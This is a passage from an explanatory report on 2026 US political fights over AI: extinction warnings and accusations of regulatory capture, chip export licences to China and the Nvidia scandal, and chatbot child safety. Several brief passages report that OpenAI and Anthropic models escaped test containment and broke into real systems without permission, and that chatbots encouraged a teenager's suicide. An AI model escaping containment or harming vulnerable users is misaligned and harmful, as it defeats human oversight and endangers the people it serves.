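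Trump's own claim was stronger, and he supported it with little more than a comparison. In one post he recalled the "Global Warming Scam", in which, he said, everyone was supposed to die of heat. A reasonable version of this argument, besides the optimists' point about past technology panics, is that nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction that would earn them much trust. That is a good reason to doubt a precise figure like 10 per cent, but it is not much evidence of what today's AI systems can do, which Trump never discussed. Roger McNamee, an investor, has a technical reason for thinking that software of this kind cannot threaten human existence. Huang also calls the risks overblown, but he sells chips, and a slowdown would hurt his sales.

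The events of the summer support part of the warning. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission, so the companies' containment methods failed. A system that can break into a company's servers is still far less capable than one that could kill everybody, and Coxon's prediction depends on how quickly AI closes that gap. Amodei's forecast about the internet is easier to check because its 12 months end in September 2027, though if it doesn't come true, that would not prove that the systems lacked the ability.

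Calling something a hoax also implies that the people behind it know it is false. Coxon had anticipated this accusation, writing that his claim about what AI's builders believe was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Hubinger gained nothing obvious by telling the public that his employer had no plan, though he and Coxon could both be sincere and still be wrong.

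### Do the companies want rules for their own benefit?

Sacks had been making this charge for about a year. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks replied on X that the company was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state bills that he said were hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture happens when a company or industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Within days, Amodei replied in a public statement that Anthropic had praised much of Trump's AI policy. He added that the California law it supported, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

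In 2026 Sacks widened the accusation to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest alarm was a "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI, according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). At a Politico event he spoke of an "orchestrated media campaign", the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026) reported. The Defense Department also used a graphic that promised "Americanism, not effective altruism", referring to a charitable movement with many members who worry about AI. Some Republicans in Congress dismissed the warnings as a money grab, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026).

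The accusation that companies want to make money is separate from the accusation that activists want to control the technology, and evidence for one does little to establish the other.

Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question makes it harder to argue that AI companies want strong rules for commercial gain, since rules that ruined them would not make them rich. Vance's suspicion makes sense only if the rules would be mild for Anthropic and OpenAI and hard on others.

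The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries routinely obtain regulation and design it for their own benefit. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration, and smaller rivals complained that the law's limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris's lead. Public health groups also backed the law. The company's interest was a good reason to read the bill closely, but not to doubt that cigarettes kill people.

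So the details of the companies' proposals matter more than the fact that they want rules. Requiring developers to get a licence before training a model would keep out newcomers and might make it impossible to release open models, which compete with the products Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Testing and reporting requirements that apply only to the largest developers would mostly burden the companies now calling for rules. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, has been working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan that would require reporting rather than licences.

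Sacks said that the companies want a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability, the law that lets people sue over harmful products. A clause in a bill protecting a company from lawsuits once officials have approved its model would be strong evidence for this suspicion. He also said that the companies want to suspend antitrust law and form a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to restrict what they produce. An agreement among leading AI companies to slow down together would have some of the same effects, whatever its motive, because none would risk being overtaken by the others. It would look less like a cartel if an outside body set the pace and enforced it.

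The companies' voluntary actions are also evidence. Both said they were pausing some evaluations after the summer's break-ins, and Altman announced that OpenAI would delay its public offering until 2027 over safety concerns. Delay is expensive, but Sacks can also explain such caution by legal risk. He told the companies they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Anthropic is harder to judge because it has always presented itself as the responsible company, so its warnings may help sell its products even if Congress never passes a law.

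Executives' private emails would be better evidence than any of this, because they could show whether executives laugh at the danger, as Sacks believes, or talk about it the way Coxon says he heard. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has asked for a select committee with the power to demand such documents, and Hawley has opened an inquiry. The public evidence so far suggests that the executives' fear is genuine, but the remedies their companies prefer may still serve the companies' interests. Sacks may also be self-interested, since he is a technology investor and his industry gains from having few rules.

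### Can a worried company slow down by itself?

Sacks's advice is sound when the danger lies in one company's product. If Anthropic thinks a model is too dangerous to release, it can withhold the model without a regulator's agreement. The advice works less well for the danger Coxon described, in which competition among companies and with China makes compromises on safety inevitable. A company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to rivals that keep building.

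The usual remedy for that kind of problem is a rule that binds everyone, but Trump and Johnson respond by citing competition with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said in Ireland. Johnson said that Congress could not impose a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. This is the only one of the four reasons that would still matter if the danger were real, since a pause that only Americans observed might leave China with the most powerful systems.

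The effect of a slowdown depends on how long it lasts and on the size of the American lead. Johnson's objection applies mostly to a moratorium, rather than to a requirement that companies test a model for some weeks before release. The argument also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it, which Coxon and Amodei doubt. Altman accepted that slowing down would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. He said that companies needed the government's help with "international coordination".

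It is unclear whether China would cooperate. Trump wrote that Xi Jinping, China's president, had "just announced" that his country would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but did not say where Xi had announced this. On the same Monday, China's spy chief warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party's hold on power. That risk gives the party some reason to negotiate, but China's foreign ministry responded to the American debate by complaining of "fearmongering".

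### Thiel and the Antichrist

Some on the right would object to international coordination on AI even if it succeeded. Vance complained that the industry's solution to its own monster was "a one world governance structure for artificial intelligence". That goes beyond the cooperation between governments that Amodei proposed. But Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir and paid for much of Vance's rise in politics, has developed a religious version of the fear of world government.

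In September and October 2025, Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world before Christ returns. Reporters obtained recordings. Thiel argued that the Antichrist would come to power by promising safety. The Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon, whether from nuclear war, climate change or AI, until frightened people accepted a single world government to prevent it. Thiel likes to cite Saint Paul's warning that destruction comes when people say "peace and safety". His examples of such a figure were the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants an international ban on building superintelligence.

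Unlike Trump, Thiel accepts that technology could end the world, but he thinks a global tyranny set up to prevent this would be about as bad. A reader can share this concern without sharing his theology. A worldwide ban on certain kinds of AI would need inspectors with access to data centres everywhere and some means of punishing countries that cheat, and a government with that much power might be impossible to remove.

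The weakness in this argument is its assumption that any international rule leads to a world state. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons by treaty and inspected each other's sites, and both kept their own governments. When Thiel made a similar argument in a June 2025 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat objected that a would-be world ruler would find uses for the surveillance and military technology Thiel invests in. Thiel replied that this was obviously not what he thought he was doing.

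### Is a strong president enough?

Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He had some grounds for the second claim, since his administration had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk.

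Those episodes show that a president can punish a company he knows about and dislikes, but not that he would learn of a dangerous model in time. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face after it happened, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing on the disclosure, according to a news report that Ted Lieu's office posted. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded with a bill that would let federal officials order companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. They evidently think officials lack a clear power to do so now. Trump later signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that a strong president is the only guardrail needed.

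Sacks relies on product liability, and the threat of lawsuits does make companies careful, but a court can't take more from a company than it owns. Amodei was talking about hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a large enough disaster might leave nobody to sue.

Trump's term ends in January 2029, and whatever informal power he holds over AI companies will pass to a successor who may be a Democrat. Conservatives usually prefer written limits to trusting whoever is in charge.

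### The Republicans who disagreed

Several Republicans broke with Trump in MS NOW's report. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said that the danger was "a real thing" and that anyone telling the president otherwise should look at what Anthropic had seen. Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina did not see the concerns as a hoax, and Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said that lawmakers should not be "cavalier". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana went furthest, describing a "Terminator risk" that AI could become something like an independent species that would "no longer work for us". Raw Story, which summarised the report, wrote that most of these Republicans struggled to say what their party's position should be.

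Cramer was talking about public opinion and Van Drew about prudence, and neither remark implies that AI could escape human control. Others outside that report came closer to Kennedy's view. Mike Rogers, then the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan and an ally of Trump, said Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Marsha Blackburn found Coxon's message alarming but "far from surprising" after the summer's break-ins. In *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms*, Blackburn (2026) still wanted America to win the race for AI supremacy but also supported legislation on catastrophic risks.

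On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass a bill on the Senate floor that would require AI companies to be able to shut down a rogue system. Rand Paul blocked it, saying it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day. A senator who feared AI could make the same objection. Thune saw no urgency and blamed Democrats for holding up a bill that the Commerce Committee had approved in 2024, according to RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026). Kennedy concluded that there was "no appetite" in his caucus.

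John Kennedy distrusted the AI executives giving the warnings about as much as Sacks did. The Washington Examiner's *John Kennedy knocks AI executives' messaging failures* reported that he called AI's developers "high-IQ, stupid people" and "terrible marketers" in a television interview. But he still wanted a switch that could turn their machines off.

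## Why do conservatives who fear China disagree about selling it AI chips?

In September 2026 Trump and Johnson both cited competition with China as a reason not to slow American AI companies. Nine months earlier, Trump had agreed to let China buy some of the chips that AI companies depend on. Many Republicans who accept his argument about competition think the chip decision gave away part of the lead he wants to protect. Sacks, Nvidia and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reply that China is weaker if its AI runs on American chips than if it learns to do without them. Both sides want the United States to stay ahead, and much of their disagreement is over how many chips China can make, how many it smuggles, and what its army does with them.

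### What an AI chip does, and who decides where it goes

Training a frontier model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does thousands at once and has fast memory beside it to supply the numbers. Developers link tens of thousands of these chips and run them for weeks or months to train a single model. Using the finished model, which is called inference, also requires chips.

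A company with more computing power can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. Clever programming makes up for some of a chip shortage, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown, but rivals can copy it and still have their extra chips. China has good researchers and, by the figures Senator Daines gave, has added far more electricity generating capacity than the United States, but it is short of advanced chips. Nvidia designs the best ones and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines from a handful of suppliers. The most important is ASML of the Netherlands, which cannot sell its best machines to China.

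The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, the federal rules on which goods companies may sell abroad and to whom. A company that wants to sell a powerful chip to China must apply for a licence, naming the buyer and the firms that will install the equipment and estimating the risk of diversion, which is the chance that the chips will end up with somebody else. Officials can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions, and their decision depends heavily on the presumption they start from. They used to start from a presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 chip, but a January 2026 rule replaced that with case-by-case review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to buy controlled American goods and are usually refused one.

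### The case for selling

In July 2025, Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them "addicted" to American technology, while keeping back the best ones.

This dependence comes from software. Programmers usually write AI programs with Nvidia's tools, which are built for Nvidia's chips, so a laboratory that switches to chips from Huawei, China's leading maker, has to rewrite and retest its code. Chinese programmers who stay with Nvidia also don't help find the faults in Huawei's tools. Sales to China move revenue from Huawei to Nvidia, which can spend it on designing its next generation of chips. Sacks, like Kratsios, extended the argument to the rest of the world. He feared that if Huawei grew strong at home, it would sell its chips abroad, as it had sold telephone networks.

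In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026) gives as his first principle that the nation "is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". His second is that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. Administration officials seem to have reasoned similarly. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they concluded after months of internal debate that selling the H200 while withholding newer designs might slow China's drive for independence without giving up the American lead.

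The claim that sales to China would fund research is the weakest part of this case. Huang has said that the Chinese market could reach about $50 billion, which would pay for a great deal of engineering. But when chips are scarce, a company can sell everything it makes elsewhere, so selling to China earns it little extra and may force American customers to wait. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana responded to that worry with the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before exporters could ship them to China.

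### The case for withholding

Banks and his allies think that sales give China the one input it lacks. Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected to an earlier round of sales in 2025, arguing that even a weakened Nvidia chip was better than what China could make. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that selling the H200 would speed up China's military modernisation. Mast, who chairs that committee, said he had sworn an oath to the United States of America and "not the United States of NVIDIA". The Hudson Institute and American Enterprise Institute scholars on this side expect a great deal from AI, which gives them a reason to care who gets the chips.

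People can support restricting chip sales even if they expect China to make good chips eventually, as long as they think a delay of a few years is valuable. The faster AI is improving, the more valuable that delay is. Someone who expects AI to transform war and industry by 2030 will accept a stronger Huawei in 2035 in exchange for the delay, but someone who expects a slower contest, decided by whose products the world adopts, will not. This may be why conservatives with the same opinion of the Chinese government reach opposite conclusions about selling it chips.

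Critics say that denying China American chips speeds up the Chinese chip development it is meant to prevent. Chinese companies did work harder on their own chips after the first American bans in 2022. But Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years earlier, so it is hard to tell how much of that effort the bans caused.

### From the H20 to the H200

The administration has tried both strategies. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. It reversed itself that July after Huang lobbied Trump, and Nvidia later agreed to give the government a share of the revenue. The reversal achieved little because Beijing turned against the chip. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" (hidden means of access), and state media called the H20 unsafe and outdated, as Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI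 GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* recounts.

When Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China in December 2025, he said the government would take 25 per cent of each sale. The same month, Nvidia and the White House got Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill (NDAA). The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. It is a generation older than Blackwell, which Washington still withholds from China, and Nvidia has since begun selling a newer generation, Vera Rubin.

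Each H200 had to pass through the United States for inspection, which also let the US government collect its cut. This added to Chinese suspicion that someone might tamper with the chips on the way, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but Nvidia had delivered none. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, insisted on approving every purchase itself.

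Later in the year, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance each received only about 10,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which cites the Financial Times. Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of their allowance off the mainland, largely in Hong Kong, but data centres there had no room for the chips.

### What Mast's records show

On 19 November 2026 Mast published the government's records of these licence applications. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets his committee disclose them in the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called it the most detailed disclosure in the law's history. Since December, Nvidia and its rival AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868, and the companies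 had shipped none of them.

Mast stressed that the buyers included Chinese military companies, the Pentagon's label for firms it believes work with China's armed forces. Four approved buyers now carry that label: Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000). Together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) points out that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June, after the date of the records. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, so about 17 per cent of the approved chips were for a company that already had the label.

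The applications themselves are harder to defend. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion "low" in every one. In April Nvidia applied to sell 40,800 H200s to a Hong Kong company whose parent is partly owned by the sister of Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman already under criminal investigation. Nvidia says it never shipped any and will not. Two firms that it listed as installers, New Matrix and Maginfra, had empty offices when New York Times reporters visited. "Both are fake companies," Mast said, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). BIS had warned exporters in May 2025 to watch for empty offices at customers' addresses. But BIS had approved only about a quarter of what the companies asked for.

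Export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The H200, an approved chip, scores about 16,000, according to a TechCrunch conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With 16-bit numbers, a common choice for training, that is roughly 1,000 trillion (10¹⁵) operations a second.

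Assume that every approved chip is as good as an H200, that all of them work together, and that they run at a third of their top speed, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. Their combined speed is then

879,868 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓ ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

At that speed they would perform 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for the largest developers, in about four days. The 20,000 or so chips that reached the mainland would take nearly six months.

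The four-day figure is a ceiling, because no single Chinese company could assemble all those chips. Commerce spread them among many buyers, and at Tom's Hardware's figure of 125 megawatts per 100,000 chips, the chips would need about 1,100 megawatts, nearly twice the combined capacity of Hong Kong's data centres. The figure also depends on the assumed speed, and falls to under three days at half of top speed. But these adjustments are too small to close the gap between four days and six months. Commerce authorised enough computing power to change China's position, but very little of it arrived, mostly because of Beijing.

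### Does China need American chips?

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his investors puts Huawei's 2026 capacity at about 750,000, though DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. If both figures are right, Huawei's capacity nearly quadrupled in a year, which supports Sacks's fear of a strong Chinese rival. The figures would also mean that by May BIS had approved more Nvidia and AMD chips combined than Huawei could make in a full year.

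According to the same transcript, Liang wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model, received 16,000, and expected the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek had already tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed repeatedly and gone back to Nvidia's. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to a Chinese company adds to China's total without taking a sale from Huawei. The dependence strategy works as Lutnick described it only when Chinese buyers can choose between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's, and for now they seem to be buying whatever they can get.

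Beijing has also limited China's dependence on American chips. It barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips and let in just a few H200s, which help most with training, where Chinese chips are weakest. Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips for inference. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. China is accepting American chips where it can't yet replace them and protecting its own chipmakers everywhere else.

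Supporters of sales could fairly answer that Washington's policy reversals taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, and that steadier sales before 2022 kept Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. Their argument is stronger for countries that are still choosing between American and Chinese equipment and have no policy of replacing either.

### Smuggling and the Chinese military

In 2025, advocates of sales treated smuggling as a minor problem. Huang said there was no evidence of diversion, and Sacks argued that inspectors could easily check whether AI server racks had been moved, since each is eight feet tall and weighs two tons. Huang dropped his claim on 3 December 2026, when he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang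 hearing*).

Nobody has published a reliable count of the smuggled chips, and the smuggling doesn't settle the argument about legal sales. Opponents of sales can argue that officials who failed to notice server racks disappearing shouldn't vouch for new customers. Supporters can reply that the chips reach China anyway, and that Washington learns more from licensed, inspected shipments than from a black market.

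The evidence about military use is mostly about ownership and contracts. RedState, drawing on the New York Times and the research firm Strider Technologies, reports that the parent company behind Nvidia's Hong Kong application runs a Shanghai supercomputing centre under a lease from China's state aerospace conglomerate. The parent company's owner also controls a maker of radar and missile components. These connections are good grounds for refusing a licence, but they don't show that Nvidia's chips have been used to design or guide any weapon.

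Huang argued in 2025 that China's army would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. If so, Chinese companies have the same reason to avoid them, and selling chips to China will not make it dependent on American ones. Export controls may not stop the army either, because military software may need only a few thousand chips, which smugglers can probably supply. Controls are therefore better suited to holding back China's largest AI companies than to keeping AI out of its army.

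### Huang's resignation and return

A personal scandal brought the argument to a crisis. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, who is not described as a relative. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Investigators suspected the company of passing them to China. Jensen Huang admitted an affair with her on 8 November and resigned four days later, after reports of a second affair, with a colleague. Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him, and it did so on 23 November. China denies the allegations against Alice Huang, and Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* notes that nobody has publicly proved them.

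The affair damaged the argument for selling H200s because licensing depends on trusting companies to know their customers and officials to check, though it doesn't show whether the sales strengthen China. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its own no-sell list in June 2025. According to the Times, Commerce's agents lost momentum after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case passed to the Justice Department late that year. Commerce, which says it followed proper procedure, added Megaspeed to the Entity List on the day Huang got his job back.

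House members questioned Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Mast afterwards described "a willful blindness to the crossroads of national security and his chips". The next day Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the same committees that Alice Huang had asked her lover for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China, a request Jensen Huang had not mentioned. Moolenaar concluded that the company had shown "a pattern of disregard for national security".

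At the public Senate hearing on 3 December, Republicans were about as harsh as Democrats. The chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Katie Britt of Alabama suggested that Huang's mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors. In his written statement, Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, but conceded that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently" where the company stood in geopolitics.

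The senators then turned to Lutnick, whose department had approved the licences. He had agreed to testify and then apparently backed out, and John Kennedy said he would vote to subpoena him. By the time of the hearing, Lutnick had promised to appear on 17 December. Bernie Moreno thought the promise was enough, but his fellow Republican Thom Tillis of North Carolina argued with him and then moved to authorise a subpoena in case Lutnick changed his mind. The committee agreed by voice vote, as Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers vow to subpoena Lutnick if he backs out of testimony* reports. Individual votes aren't recorded in a voice vote, so the number of Republicans who supported the motion is unknown. UA.News' *Senate Banking Committee approves motion to subpoena Lutnick*, citing The Hill, describes the vote as probably unanimous.

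### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them. They paid data centres in Malaysia or Singapore for computing time and trained their models there over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this business to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of advanced American chips. In 2023, BIS had stopped exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it had not said whether this covered renting.

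Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that the data centre will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H200s. At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would take more than 12 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the limit rules out training a frontier model at a single site or at linked sites. Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent company and the exporter files monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes an exemption for computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those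 that suggest products to shoppers.

In its announcement, BIS (2026) acknowledged that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS normally writes export rules itself. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, takes the wording as a sign that the administration was divided over whether to issue the rule. Lutnick's department had lost control of the policy, at least on this question.

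WilmerHale also identifies a legal weakness in the rule. BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, and BIS had supported a bill to change the law. A data centre operator challenging the rule could cite both facts to argue that only Congress can extend the controls to renting.

### The chip bills

Congress may do so soon. After Huang's return, lawmakers worked to attach several chip bills to the NDAA, and by early December House and Senate leaders had agreed on three. Citing people familiar with the negotiations, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Scott gave the last approval needed shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. As of 4 December, leaders had not released the text.

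Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House. His first version would have let congressional committees review and block chip sales to China, as they can review arms sales, and his committee approved it by a large bipartisan majority in January 2026 although Sacks had attacked it. Eastland credits the current version to Banks and writes that it would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues described the November draft as a permanent ban on the most advanced chips, so negotiators may have shortened it. The bill would also stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania supports that provision, which would give the new rental rule the firmer legal basis it needs.

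The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced in 2025, targets smuggling. It would make the Commerce Department require exporters to equip advanced chips with location tracking or monitor their inventory in some other way. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate its processors for government audits.

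The MATCH Act is meant to slow the growth in Huawei's output that worries Sacks by restricting the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose controls on foreign toolmakers directly. An earlier version would have banned those companies from servicing equipment already in China, while the current one would let them ask Washington for permission. The bill would be expensive for ASML, which expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China.

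The provisions lawmakers circulated in November included a fourth proposal, the BLADE Act. Lau and colleagues list it without saying what it would do, and it is not among the measures that Eastland says the negotiators approved.

Trump will find the package hard to veto. He wants the defence money, including funds for the war in Iran, according to Darrell West of the Brookings Institution in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He has also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell or Vera Rubin chips, so the ban on selling them, the best-known part of AI OVERWATCH, would write his position into law. As Eastland describes it, the ban starts one generation above the H200, and Commerce could go on licensing H200s case by case. If Trump signs the bill in December 2026 and Congress sets the ban at its minimum length, the ban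 will expire in June 2028, while he is still president.

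## Why do child-safety conservatives compare chatbots with social media?

The defence bill that lawmakers want to use for the chip controls may also include a child-safety measure. Hawley and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, want to let more victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that a broad amendment to the Senate's version of the bill contains their proposal.

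Conservatives who start from child safety usually justify such bills by pointing to social media. They say that Washington left the platforms alone, children suffered, and the law protected the companies when parents sued. They argue that the same thing is happening with chatbots, in a more intimate form. A social media feed shows a teenager what other people have posted, while a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant, talks to the teenager alone and at any hour. In Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley calls this "the worst kind of grooming" and says that a human who did the same thing would be in jail. Marsha Blackburn told The Daily Signal that logistics, manufacturing and communications are all regulated, and that only companies in "the virtual space" are not.

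The history is partly right. Congress passed a privacy law for children under 13 in 1998 and then did very little about children online for a quarter of a century. But the companies have begun to pay. Meta's settlement with the states, announced in August 2026, provides for payments of up to about $17 billion if the court approves it, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. Researchers also dispute how much harm social media did. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames it for much of the rise in teenage depression, while a committee of the National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2023 that research had not established a population-wide effect on adolescents' health. Child-safety conservatives can treat that dispute as a reason to act early, because researchers are still arguing about Instagram after more than 15 years,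 and a similar wait for proof about chatbots would last until today's children are adults.

### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Parents lost many early lawsuits against platforms because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a stranger defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the stranger but not Facebook. Courts applied the same rule when adults used platforms to find and abuse children.

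Section 230 protects a service only from liability for other people's information. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content counts as its provider, and a chatbot's sentences come from a model that its owner trained and adjusted. During the 2023 arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a program that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's material, and that Section 230 would not protect it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said that it does not cover generative AI.

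An AI company can argue that its model learned from other people's writing and responds to whatever the user types. That argument is fairly strong when a chatbot summarises a web page, since courts have protected search engines that display extracts from sites. It is weak when a chatbot plays a teenager's girlfriend, because no third party wrote its lines. Section 230 protection may therefore differ from one conversation to the next, and courts have not settled the question. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor that December.

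If judges decide that Section 230 does not cover chatbots, the comparison with social media fails at an important point, because families will have been able to sue from the beginning. Sacks relies on such lawsuits when he argues that product liability is enough to keep AI companies careful. But companies can still avoid open court by requiring private arbitration in their terms of service. In November 2026 Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill to stop companies from enforcing arbitration terms that a user accepted before the dispute arose, in cases where a minor was harmed online. Myriam Gilles, a law professor who testified for the bill, said that victims whose cases end up in secret arbitration can sue "in name only".

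### The families and their lawsuits

CBN News' *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching* recounts three parents' testimony to Hawley's Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Matthew Raine's son Adam, who was 16, began using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. His father said that it became "a suicide coach" and brought up suicide in well over a thousand messages. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died at 14 after a long attachment to a chatbot that played his girlfriend on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. A second mother, who did not give her name, said that chatbots had damaged her son's mental health and turned him against the family's church. She also said that Character.AI had tried to move her case into arbitration and limit its liability to $100.

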